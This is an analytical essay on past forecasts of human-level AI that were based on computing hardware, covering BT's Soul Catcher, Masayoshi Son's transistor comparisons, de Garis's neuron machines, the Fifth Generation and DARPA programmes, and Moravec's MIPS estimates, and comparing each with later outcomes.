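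The 2026 date in the table has already proved wrong, because memory prices fell more slowly after 2010. At the retail price of March 2026, 10¹⁵ bits of memory cost about $1.4 million. Disk prices stayed closer to what was expected. Gray expected storage to become a hundred times cheaper in ten years, and extending his 1999 prices at that rate gives about $600 to $6,000 for 100 terabytes in 2015. AI Impacts calculated $3,000 for 100 terabytes, the top of its range for how much a human brain stores. An AI forecast based on disk storage would have had the hardware date right, but no machine could hold a convincing conversation in 2015.

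Merkle concluded from Landauer's work that a machine with human skills might need little more hardware than existed in 1988, if someone knew how to organise it. If the requirement is this small, hardware is no longer an obstacle, and the hardware trend cannot help to predict when such a machine will arrive. The forecast then depends entirely on how soon someone works out the organisation, as it did in Turing's argument.

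### British Telecom's Soul Catcher

In 1996 researchers at British Telecom (BT) used the growth of storage capacity to predict that a human life could be recorded. Chris Winter, who led the company's artificial life team, described what he called the Soul Catcher, a memory chip behind the eye, attached to the optic nerve, that would store its owner's every thought and sensation. The Irish Times' *A la recherche du temps perdu* reports that BT's researchers expected chips with 10 million megabytes, or 10 terabytes, within 30 years. Science Musings' *Immortality for everyone on a chip of silicon* gives the year as 2025 and the capacity as a library of 30 million volumes.

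The 30 years match the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. Ten terabytes was over a million times the capacity of an average PC chip in 1996, and a millionfold increase at that rate takes 30 years. Peter Cochrane (1998), BT's head of research, expected in *A Glimpse of the Future (a web of unnatural laws)* that his laptop would become a thousand times more powerful every ten years. At that faster rate, a millionfold increase takes 20 years.

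The amount of storage required was at least as uncertain as the rate at which storage would grow. According to Wellcome Collection, the BT researcher Ian Pearson estimated that the brain processes 10 terabytes of data in a lifetime. Over 70 years of waking hours, that is about 54,000 bits per second, which is 27,000 times Landauer's rate of remembering but about 1% of the rate needed to stream high-definition video. Gray, whose 1999 lecture included a plan for a device that records everything a person sees and hears, estimated that a lifetime would require 25 gigabytes for everything read, a few terabytes for everything heard and 8,000 terabytes for good video. By his figures, the Soul Catcher could hold a lifetime of sound but only one eight-hundredth of the video. If storage doubled every 18 months, it would take another 14 years to grow 800-fold, which moves the date to 2040.

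By 2025 the densest flash memory chips held two trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes, a fortieth of the 10 terabytes BT had predicted. Manufacturers stacked 32 of these chips in a package that held 8 terabytes, so the prediction was nearly right if the whole package counts as one chip. Chips of ordinary computer memory held at most about 4 gigabytes, 1/2,500 of the predicted capacity. Ten terabytes of disk storage had cost about $300 in 2015.

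Nobody has recorded a lifetime of thoughts, because the difficulty is in capturing them rather than storing them. A device on the optic nerve would record signals from the eye, not thoughts. The Irish Times quotes Professor Rose of the Open University, who objected at the time that the recording would be meaningless without an understanding of activity across millions of nerve cells. BT funded the idea, but reports of the cost differ. Observers told The Irish Times it was £20 million, about 7% of the company's research budget, while Wellcome Collection gives £40 million.

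### Masayoshi Son's 30 billion transistors

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology company SoftBank, compared the number of transistors on a chip with the number of cells in the brain. In 2010 he told shareholders that the human cerebrum has about 30 billion cells and that in 2018 a single chip would, by Moore's law, have more transistors than that. He added that he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier and got the same answer. He justified the comparison by saying that brain cells work exactly like transistors, which are either on or off.

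Son repeated the forecast in 2015 and again in 2017, at a trade show in Barcelona. There he predicted that within 30 years a chip would have an IQ of 10,000 and a million times as many switches as the brain, Sabin reported in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*. Sabin noted that the usual estimate for the brain is 86 billion neurons, not 30 billion, but Son was not worried about the exact number.

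| Processor | Year | Transistors | Pieces of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | 21 billion | 1 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 1 |
| Apple M1 Ultra | 2022 | 114 billion | 2 |
| Apple M3 Max | 2023 | 92 billion | 1 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 2 |

Son's hardware date was about right. In 2019 the chip maker Xilinx announced a programmable chip with 35 billion transistors, spread over several pieces of silicon, and a year later NVIDIA's A100 passed 30 billion on a single piece. He was also right that the number of neurons made little difference to the date. Going from 30 to 86 billion transistors takes one and a half doublings, or three years at Moore's revised rate, and processors passed 86 billion in 2022 or 2023.

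The type of chip made a bigger difference. Flash memory uses one transistor for each memory cell, so a 64-gigabit flash chip with two bits in each cell has about 34 billion transistors. Manufacturers announced such chips in early 2010, a few months before Son's speech. If memory chips count, the hardware date had already passed when he spoke.

A transistor is a poor match for a neuron because it is a single switch, while a neuron combines signals from as many as 10,000 synapses of different strengths before it fires. Storing one byte for the strength of each synapse, as Schwartz proposed, takes 80,000 bits per neuron. Fast memory on a processor usually uses six transistors per bit, so each neuron would need 480,000 transistors, not counting those used for arithmetic. For 86 billion neurons the total is about 4 × 10¹⁶, or 120,000 times as many as Rubin has. At the growth rate Son assumed,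 a millionfold in 30 years, the number of transistors on a chip would rise from 30 billion in 2018 to 4 × 10¹⁶ in about 2049, so matching the brain's synapses instead of its cells delays his date by 31 years.

Speed has the opposite effect, because transistors in a processor can switch more than a billion times a second, while a neuron in Schwartz's model sends about 100 spikes a second. One circuit can therefore do the work of many neurons in turn if there is enough memory to hold their states. A transistor count leaves out this speed. Moravec used transistor prices in his early work but later counted instructions per second, which depend on switching speed.

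An IQ of 10,000 cannot be derived from any count, because IQ measures how a person compares with other people. The average score is 100, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and the highest scores are around 200. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. Son did not explain how to convert transistors into IQ points and argued only that something with a million times more transistors ought to be smarter.

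Son's forecast also served a business purpose. In his 2010 speech, he presented SoftBank's 30-year plan to become one of the ten most valuable companies in the world, and told shareholders that this would require the share price to rise 70- or 80-fold. He said that SoftBank's people were not futurists and that carrying out the vision mattered more than predicting accurately. By the time of the Barcelona speech, SoftBank had bought the chip designer ARM for $32 billion and was raising a $100 billion fund to invest in technology companies, including AI developers.

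The transistor count was a convenient unit for Son as an investor in chips. The trend was familiar and had held for decades, and shareholders could picture 30 billion transistors next to 30 billion brain cells. He needed them to accept the direction of the trend more than any particular year, which may be why he used such different growth rates in one speech. He predicted chips with a million times as many transistors as the brain has cells by 2100, and elsewhere 10²⁰ times as many within a hundred years. His interest in the outcome does not make the forecast wrong, and the part that anyone could check was nearly right. But no evidence supported the step from transistors to intelligence, on which the investment case depended.

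### De Garis's artificial neurons

Hugo de Garis, who led the Brain Builder Group at the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, wanted to build artificial neurons. In 1989 he predicted that within one or two human generations engineers would be able to make brain-like computers with millions or even billions of them. He based this on progress in microelectronics and the revival of research into neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. He expected the world to face a decision about machines more intelligent than people in 20 to 50 years (2009 to 2039).

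In the mid-1990s de Garis set a much nearer target, an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He planned to generate small networks at random, repeatedly keep and vary the ones that performed best, and then join thousands of the best together, rather than design the circuits himself. An American company built the project's computer, which could handle about 75 million neurons, one thirteenth of the target. The project ended without a working artificial brain.

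A neuron count is even harder to interpret than a transistor count, because a designer can make an artificial neuron as simple or as elaborate as the hardware allows. De Garis's neurons exchanged single-bit signals. Llama-3.1-405B, which interrogators could not reliably tell from a person, has 126 layers, each with 53,248 of the units that researchers usually compare to neurons. The total is 6.7 million, less than a tenth of the number that de Garis's machine could handle. The model's 405 billion parameters correspond more closely to synapses, and the brain has 25 to 2,500 times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

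## Hardware targets in the Japanese and American programmes of the 1980s

In the 1980s the Japanese and American governments each paid for a ten-year programme to build computers that could see, understand language and reason. Both set numerical hardware targets without starting from an estimate of the brain's computing power. Japan's Fifth Generation project (1982 to 1992) measured its machines in logical inferences per second, a count of reasoning steps. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme (1983 to 1993) mostly used instructions per second and estimated how many each ability would need. Japan reached its hardware target, and DARPA achieved speech recognition on schedule. Neither programme produced its intended general reasoning system, and DARPA cancelled its self-driving vehicle halfway through.

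### Logical inferences per second

A program in a logic programming language is a list of facts and rules. Suppose the facts are that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Carla's grandparent, the computer applies the rule, which splits the question into finding Carla's parent and finding that person's parent. It then looks up each answer among the facts. These three steps are three logical inferences, and a machine's speed in LIPS is the number of logical inferences it can do per second.

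The planners chose their unit based on what they thought computers would be for. The project's own *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains that they took logical inference from stored knowledge to be the core function of future computers, so they chose logic programming as the main language. If translation, speech understanding and expert reasoning all consist of inferences, then a machine that makes inferences faster should be better at all of them. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which funded the project, also started a supercomputer project for scientific calculation in January 1982, with a target of 10 billion FLOP/s.

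The Fifth Generation's target was 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). An ordinary computer needs very roughly 100 to 1,000 instructions for one inference, so this was comparable to 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. The engineers met the target by dividing the work among many processors. One reviewer's *Evaluation Report* credits this parallel processing for the result and describes several programs that sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors.

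Another reviewer, in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, also put the machines at about 100 million LIPS but warned that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". This is probably due in part to the project's new language, KL1. A KL1 program commits to a rule once it finds one that fits, whereas a program in Prolog, the standard logic language, can go back and try another. An inference in KL1 therefore involves slightly different work from one in Prolog.

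### Translation, speech and reasoning in Japan

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. By 1989, computer specialists told the Los Angeles Times (1989), the project had moved away from advancing artificial intelligence and was leading in parallel processing and logic programming instead. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States were impressed and thought it was on track, which was correct by the standard they were using, computer engineering.

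The abilities were still missing when the project ended. In October 1992, leading Japanese researchers met in Tokyo to list the major unsolved applications of AI. *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence and Grand Challenge AI Applications*, by the workshop's organiser, Kitano, gives the list, which includes speech-to-speech translation, intelligent vehicles, and robots that do daily tasks.

Kitano also reports progress in translating Japanese phrases that join two nouns with "no", where the right English version depends on the nouns. Traditional translation systems got about 40% to 50% of these phrases right, while a system that looked up similar phrases in a store of past translations got 89%. A program that Waltz helped to develop used the same approach on census forms and assigned 57% of occupations to the correct category, compared with 37% for a system of hand-written rules.

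These gains depended on having many examples to consult, which LIPS does not measure. Making inferences a thousand times faster does not correct bad rules. The Fifth Generation's planners had chosen a unit that suited their theory of intelligence, but the theory turned out to be wrong for translation, so meeting the target helped little.

### What DARPA thought each ability would need

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the programme's founding plan, proposed three military applications: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning aid for naval commanders. It then listed the abilities these required, with a computing speed and a series of dated goals for each. The years in the table are US government fiscal years.

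| Ability | Instructions per second | Intermediate goal | Later goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in a cockpit | 40 million | 1986: 100 words, one known speaker | 1989: 200 words, any speaker |
| Speech in a command centre | 20 billion | 1988: 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker | 1992: 10,000 words, any speaker |
| Written language | 1 billion | 1988: paragraph-length intelligence reports | 1993: streams of text, with planning support |
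| Vision for the vehicle | 10 to 100 billion, eventually 1 trillion | 1988: match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | 1992: reconnaissance in changing surroundings |

DARPA put the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 at 30 to 40 million instructions per second, which was fast enough only for the cockpit system. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 200 to 500 pounds and run on less than a kilowatt, so a room-sized supercomputer would have been unusable even if it met the speed target.

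DARPA measured reasoning speed in rules per second. It planned to use expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The vehicle's navigation system would need about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rules per second, while existing systems managed 50 to 100. Applying one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions, and more as situations became more complicated. DARPA warned that such figures were useful only for comparison. A rule was therefore a much larger unit than a Japanese inference, and its size was no more fixed.

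### Scaling up a laboratory robot

DARPA estimated the computing power needed for vision by scaling up from an existing program. A university robot that steered itself down corridors needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. Walking pace would require a computer about a thousand times faster. DARPA's vehicle would have to go faster still, through more complicated scenes, while doing other jobs.

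The numbers can be reconstructed from the performance of a similar robot that Moravec built at Stanford. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) says the robot took about ten minutes per metre on a computer running a million instructions per second, which comes to 600 million instructions per metre. At 60 km/h, the highest speed DARPA assumed in its vision estimate, a vehicle covers 16.7 metres a second and would need 10 billion instructions per second, which is the bottom of DARPA's range.

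The starting point was less clear. DARPA wrote that reaching a trillion operations per second would take a millionfold improvement over affordable machines, which ran at less than 100 million. But a trillion is only 10,000 times 100 million. A millionfold gap fits if the starting point is a laboratory computer like Moravec's. At a thousandfold per decade, the pace Waltz took from DARPA, the 10,000-fold gap would take 13 years to close and the millionfold gap 20, but the last vision goal was nine years away.

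Time's *Over Hill, over Dale* put the vision requirement at nearly 10 billion instructions per second, about ten times the speed of supercomputers at the time. DARPA's figures for conventional machines imply a larger gap, a factor of at least 250. Supercomputers were fast mainly at repeating the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so their quoted speeds were a poor guide to how fast they would run a vision program.

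The dates for the vehicle programme came from negotiation, not from a hardware trend. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), Clinton Kelly, who organised the programme, asked vision researchers what milestones were reasonable, thought their answers too cautious, and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that he considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard. The milestones were therefore partly a way of putting pressure on researchers, and it would be unfair to score them as neutral forecasts.

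### Speech on time, vision late

By the end of the programme, researchers had met DARPA's goal of building working systems that recognised continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The written-language systems beat their targets for vocabulary and error rate. Roland and Shiman partly credit faster computers, but the methods had also changed. Researchers used statistical models that estimated from recordings how likely a sound was to represent a particular part of a word, and which words tended to follow each other. DARPA's plan had put more emphasis on matching sounds to stored templates and on collecting knowledge about pronunciation and grammar.

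DARPA wanted a general expert system that could handle 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 of them a second. It hired two companies to build the software, and neither succeeded, though programs written for a single purpose did useful work. One that planned military transport reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to pay for all of the programme's AI research.

Vision fell furthest short. The table compares the vehicle's planned performance, as the National Research Council gives it, with what the vehicle did.

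| Planned date | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Drive on roads at up to 10 km/h | Averaged 3 km/h in 1985, reached 10 km/h in 1986 |
| 1986 | Avoid fixed obstacles on roads | Steered around plastic bins in 1987 |
| 1987 | Drive off-road at up to 5 km/h | Drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h from August 1987 |
| 1989 | Drive off-road at up to 10 km/h | DARPA had cancelled the vehicle in April 1988 |
| 1990 | Drive on roads at up to 80 km/h | Top speed was 20 km/h, in 1987 |

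The early goals were met within about a year, but the off-road result is weaker than this suggests. The vehicle completed only about three quarters of its runs, on routes chosen to exclude obstacles too small for it to detect.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle never had the computing power that DARPA thought it needed. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes its first configuration, in which separate subsystems for vision, navigation and piloting ran on an image processor and several Intel boards that were essentially personal computers. The contractor, Martin Marietta, bought what was available because it had to give public demonstrations before DARPA's new parallel machines were ready. By 1989 such vehicles could run about 100 million instructions per second, a hundredth of the lowest estimate of what they needed.

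Inadequate hardware caused some of the vehicle's failures. One program for following roads on uneven ground ran too slowly to use. But most of the problems Roland and Shiman describe were in interpreting images. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and mud from other vehicles confused the vision system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. Each type of road seemed to need its own program. Roland and Shiman conclude that extra computing power helped vision less than it helped any other part of the AI research, because nobody had a method that interpreted the images reliably.

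Scaling up an existing program works only if the program already does the job on a small scale, as speech recognisers did with small vocabularies. Navigating a corridor was not a small-scale version of driving across country, so a computer a thousand times faster would only have made the corridor robot fail sooner.

As in Japan, DARPA's hardware target lasted longer than the plans for the AI abilities that had justified it. The original plan called for a signal processor that could do a trillion operations per second by the end of the 1980s. Stephen Squires, who ran the computer design programme, had backed machines such as the Connection Machine for AI, but from 1987 he turned towards a supercomputer that could do a trillion FLOP/s, mainly for scientific calculation. Intel's ASCI Red became the first supercomputer to reach that speed, in late 1996.

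### The hardware that later did the job

Other vehicles soon drove much faster on very little hardware. By 1989 a car at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had reached 100 km/h with 12 computers, each running 10 million instructions per second. It used about 4 million instructions per metre, 1/140 of what Moravec's robot used. The car tracked only a few small patches of the image, such as the edges of the road, and relied on the regular layout of the autobahn. It had no obstacle detection, and puddles could cause errors.

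In 1991 Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN passed 80 km/h, DARPA's goal for 1990. ALVINN was a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving, so its programmers did not have to decide which features of the road mattered. DARPA's planners had paid little attention to neural networks. A later Carnegie Mellon car ran on a notebook computer.

AFCEA, an association for military electronics, credits better processors for the progress of robot vehicles, and the National Research Council notes that their speed and computing power rose together. But by the Council's figures, road speeds rose about 10,000-fold between 1980 and 1989, while the vehicles' computing power rose only about 200-fold. The remaining factor of 50 came from better programs, easier roads, and sensors such as laser scanners, which measure distances directly so that the computer does not have to work them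 out from pictures.

The speech estimate was also too high for a limited version of the task. In 1997 Dragon Systems sold dictation software that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words on a home computer. The 133-megahertz processor it required could execute at most about 270 million instructions per second, roughly one seventy-fifth of DARPA's 20 billion. However, the software first had to adapt to its user's voice, while DARPA's final system was meant to work without doing so.

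For broader versions of the same abilities, the estimates look low. From 2019 Tesla fitted its cars with a computer capable of about 144 trillion 8-bit operations per second, over a hundred times DARPA's long-range figure for vision, but a driver still had to supervise. DARPA's estimate for speech was surprisingly close. Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech model, can turn speech in dozens of languages into English text. By a rough count, its largest version does about 80 billion arithmetic operations per second of speech, only four times DARPA's figure for recognising 10,000 words of English.

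Estimating hardware needs from the task narrowed the uncertainty. DARPA's speech figure was within a factor of 100 of both later systems, whereas the brain estimates of Schwartz and Moravec differed by a factor of 100,000. But this method could not give the planners a date, because the systems that eventually worked had learned from data. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings, and a requirement for instructions per second on board a vehicle or in a command centre does not include the computing used for that training.

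## Instructions per second: Hans Moravec's forecasts from 1974 to 1998

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast human-level machines for more than twenty years. He measured computers by speed because slow computers held back his own work on robot vision. He raised his estimate of the computing speed needed to match the brain from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in 1988 and 10¹⁴ in 1998. In 1998 he predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach that speed in the 2020s. This was about right if arithmetic on a graphics chip counts, but ordinary processors fall short by a factor of about 200. His date for general-purpose robots was much too early.

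### Counting switches in the 1970s

At Stanford, Moravec was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he explains that the program needed several minutes of computing for each picture. Testing a change often meant running the program on tens of pictures, which took hours. Many ideas that might have improved it would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, so trying them was impractical.

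To find out how far computers fell short of the brain, Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, defined computing power by how many different states a machine can move to and how quickly. If it can go to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its power is log₂ N / t bits per second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, executed a million instructions per second and had about 2²⁷ possible instructions, which gives 27 million bits per second. Different sequences of instructions often have the same result, so Moravec reduced this figure to 8.5 million.

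Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or does not and can change 1,000 times a second. That makes 4 × 10¹³ bits per second, nearly five million times the PDP-10's power, a ratio he rounded to a million. A million PDP-10s execute 10¹² instructions per second, which *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives as his first estimate, made in 1974.

This comparison measures the brain by its switches but the computer by its instructions. Moravec pointed out that a processor with 100,000 switching devices could reach 10¹² bits per second if engineers rewired it for every task. By that measure, the brain is only 40 times ahead. The price of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so a 40-fold gap would close in eight years and a millionfold gap in thirty.

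Moravec expected to close the larger gap in ten years. A small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. He thought prices would fall a hundredfold in the first five years, because cheap processors were about to find a mass market as pocket calculators had, and tenfold in the next five. The same power would then cost $1 million in 1986. But Moravec recalls that a workstation as powerful as a PDP-10 still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. At HumanProgress's price of $640 per gigaflop, 10¹² FLOP/s cost about $640,000 in 2000, so the forecast was up to 14 years early.

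Moravec made a more cautious and more accurate forecast in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). He calculated that 10,000 of the best supercomputers would match a brain and cost $100 billion. He expected the price to fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, so a machine that matched a brain would cost $10 million at the end of the century.

### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, thought computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". He was more careful in his written response, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even on computers a billion times more powerful. He thought existing computers could reach it with good enough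 programs, but allowed that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase Moravec asked for.

McCarthy also proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-point picture, and human vision applies about a thousand such operations. Fully processing one picture should therefore take 160,000 seconds, just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were the only obstacle, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture, though very slowly.

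Moravec had no program that could do this. His best defence is that speed matters for finding the right program as well as for running it, since a researcher who waits two days for each result cannot test many ideas. Memory was also a problem, because a million-point picture at one byte per point would have filled about 85% of the PDP-10's memory. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he later allowed that McCarthy's view can seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing".

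Vision eventually improved with more computing power. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, who had spent months at Oxford designing specialised vision systems. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computation beat his approach. This result supports Moravec's emphasis on hardware. But Moravec had also written in 1976 that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, a claim McCarthy called simply false. The system that beat Albanie's approach depended on learning, and Moravec's 1976 essay offered no working method for learning.

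### From the retina to the whole brain

By the 1980s Moravec had stopped counting switches. He later explained that the same number of switching events can do very different amounts of useful work, depending on how the parts fit together. Instead, he started with the retina, whose job researchers understood fairly well, and estimated how many instructions a computer needs to do that job.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The retina has about a million nerve fibres running to the brain, each of which signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. It processes about ten images a second, so it makes 10 million detections a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The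 brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec scaled the figure up accordingly to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec based the retina figure on programs that did a similar job. Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling that figure up to the whole brain, which he called "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. In 1988 he had scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and *The Universal Robot* (1991) repeats the result, 10¹³ operations per second. That result depends on the neuron counts used. The 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which makes the total only 10¹².

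Anders Sandberg questioned the change in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange published by the same journal. He preferred neuron counts because the retina is a thin, highly specialised sheet, while much of the brain is a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec replied that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume. He admitted that the error could go either way, since the retina might be unusually efficient because vision is so important, or unusually limited because it must be thin enough for light to pass through.

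Sandberg also made his own estimate from groups of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He counted about 10¹⁴ connections between groups, each carrying 100 spikes a second, and allowed one instruction per spike. This gives 10¹⁶ instructions per second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Schwartz's estimate of 10¹⁸ was higher still because he wanted to copy every neuron. Moravec allowed only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed that efficient programs would imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

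Raising the requirement from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ instructions per second hardly changed the hardware date, because the price of computing power had begun to fall faster. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) found that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. The table starts from a round figure of 100 MIPS for $1,000 in 1998.

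| Doubling time | Date for 10¹³ | Date for 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2031 | 2038 |
| 18 months | 2023 | 2028 |
| 1 year | 2015 | 2018 |

At the old two-year pace, the higher requirement delays the date from 2031 to 2038. The 18-month pace brings it forward to 2028. His published date, the 2020s, therefore assumes slower growth than he saw in the late 1990s.

### One megabyte per MIPS

Moravec also estimated memory. He noticed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, or one megabyte per MIPS. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations per second, and for the best supercomputers of 1998 both figures were a trillion. At this ratio, a computer takes about one second to run through its whole memory.

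He illustrated the rule with early Macintosh computers, which all ran at half a MIPS. The first had an eighth of a megabyte and seemed very fast, but could run only small programs. Machines with half a megabyte ran larger programs at a tolerable speed. Those with four megabytes, eight seconds' worth of memory at that speed, were intolerably slow. Moravec thought customers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory.

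Moravec assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses that each store about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. He also estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, which is a ratio of one megabyte per MIPS. If computers kept to that ratio, a forecaster could use either storage or speed and get the same hardware date.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The ratio would have been ten megabytes per MIPS with Moravec's 1988 speed estimate, or with his 1998 estimate and Schwartz's count of 10¹⁵ synapses. Moravec also knew of exceptions to the rule, such as video processors, which have far more speed than memory, and automatic data libraries, where the reverse is true. One second suited computers that work with people, but that is no reason to expect the same ratio in a machine with a different job.

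### What each level of speed had achieved

Moravec's stronger evidence for using MIPS was a list of what robots could do at different speeds.

| MIPS | Visual ability | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot | Simple vision programs |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches | Cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
| 100 | Follow roads | Long trips by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
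| 1,000 | Sense rough three-dimensional surroundings | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The Munich car that reached 100 km/h with 12 computers of 10 MIPS each fits the third row. The last row is a projection that a computer a thousand times faster would do an hour's work in a few seconds. The human requirement of 100 million MIPS is 10,000 times the figure at the end of the list, so Moravec was extrapolating by as large a factor as his evidence covered.

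He also explained how speed leads to new abilities. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were efficient ones carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many possibilities that its parameters were better learned from examples than set by a programmer. Programs for reading printed text followed this pattern, with hand-made rules at 10 MIPS and trainable systems above 100, and so did speech recognition. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, trained on hundreds of hours of recordings, recognised several thousand words from any English speaker with about 115 MIPS. DARPA had expected command-centre speech recognition to need 20,000 MIPS.

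This argument is better than the list alone because it explains why speed and ability would rise together. It also shows that MIPS leaves out the examples a learning program needs in addition to speed.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

Moravec reconciled AI's slow progress with the view that computing power drives it by arguing that AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. In the mid-1960s they used $10 million supercomputers. As funding shrank, they moved to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in the decade. Falling computing prices therefore gave them less expensive machines instead of faster ones. Speed started to rise only in the 1990s, passing 100 MIPS by 1997.

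The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available. If progress depends on the typical computer, laboratories could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had more than 1 MIPS before 1990, and Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines.

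Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money for real supercomputers, and that the Connection Machine was a disappointment in practice. In 1992 he tried to run his robot mapping program on a 4,096-processor model. Slow communication between the processors limited the machine to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. Pooling all the equipment in 1% of AI laboratories would make each of those laboratories a hundred times more powerful, which he considered equal to about seven years of progress.

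He then turned his intuition into a small model. He assumed that a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, that the cost of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers | Computing for each | Year when hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years to make the necessary discoveries. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how discoveries depend on both people and machines. Without one, and with no diminishing returns to adding researchers, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

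Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked fields such as chess and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they obviously needed speed. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster computers would not necessarily fix. Moravec agreed that a human-level machine would need terabytes of knowledge, and that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had vastly more computing power. But his model never included the time needed to gather that knowledge, so Hanson's objection still applies to the capability date, though not to the hardware date.

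### What $1,000 bought

Moravec chose $1,000 for economic reasons. He wrote in 1998 that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars would within a decade be powerful enough to imitate a person, but that nobody would use one for this when millions of people were available. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans.

The table shows how many operations per second $1,000 bought. The rows for 2017, 2024 and 2025 use the list price of the processor or graphics card alone.

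| Year | Hardware | Operation counted | Per second for $1,000 | Share of 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Personal computer | Instructions | about 10⁸ | 0.0001% |
| 2000 | Low-cost computer cluster | FLOP | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 0.002% |
| 2017 | NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, $699 | 32-bit FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 16% |
| 2024 | 16-core desktop processor, $649 | Instructions | about 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.5% |
| 2025 | NVIDIA RTX 5080, $999 | 32-bit FLOP | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 56% |
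| 2025 | The same card | 16-bit FLOP | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 110% |

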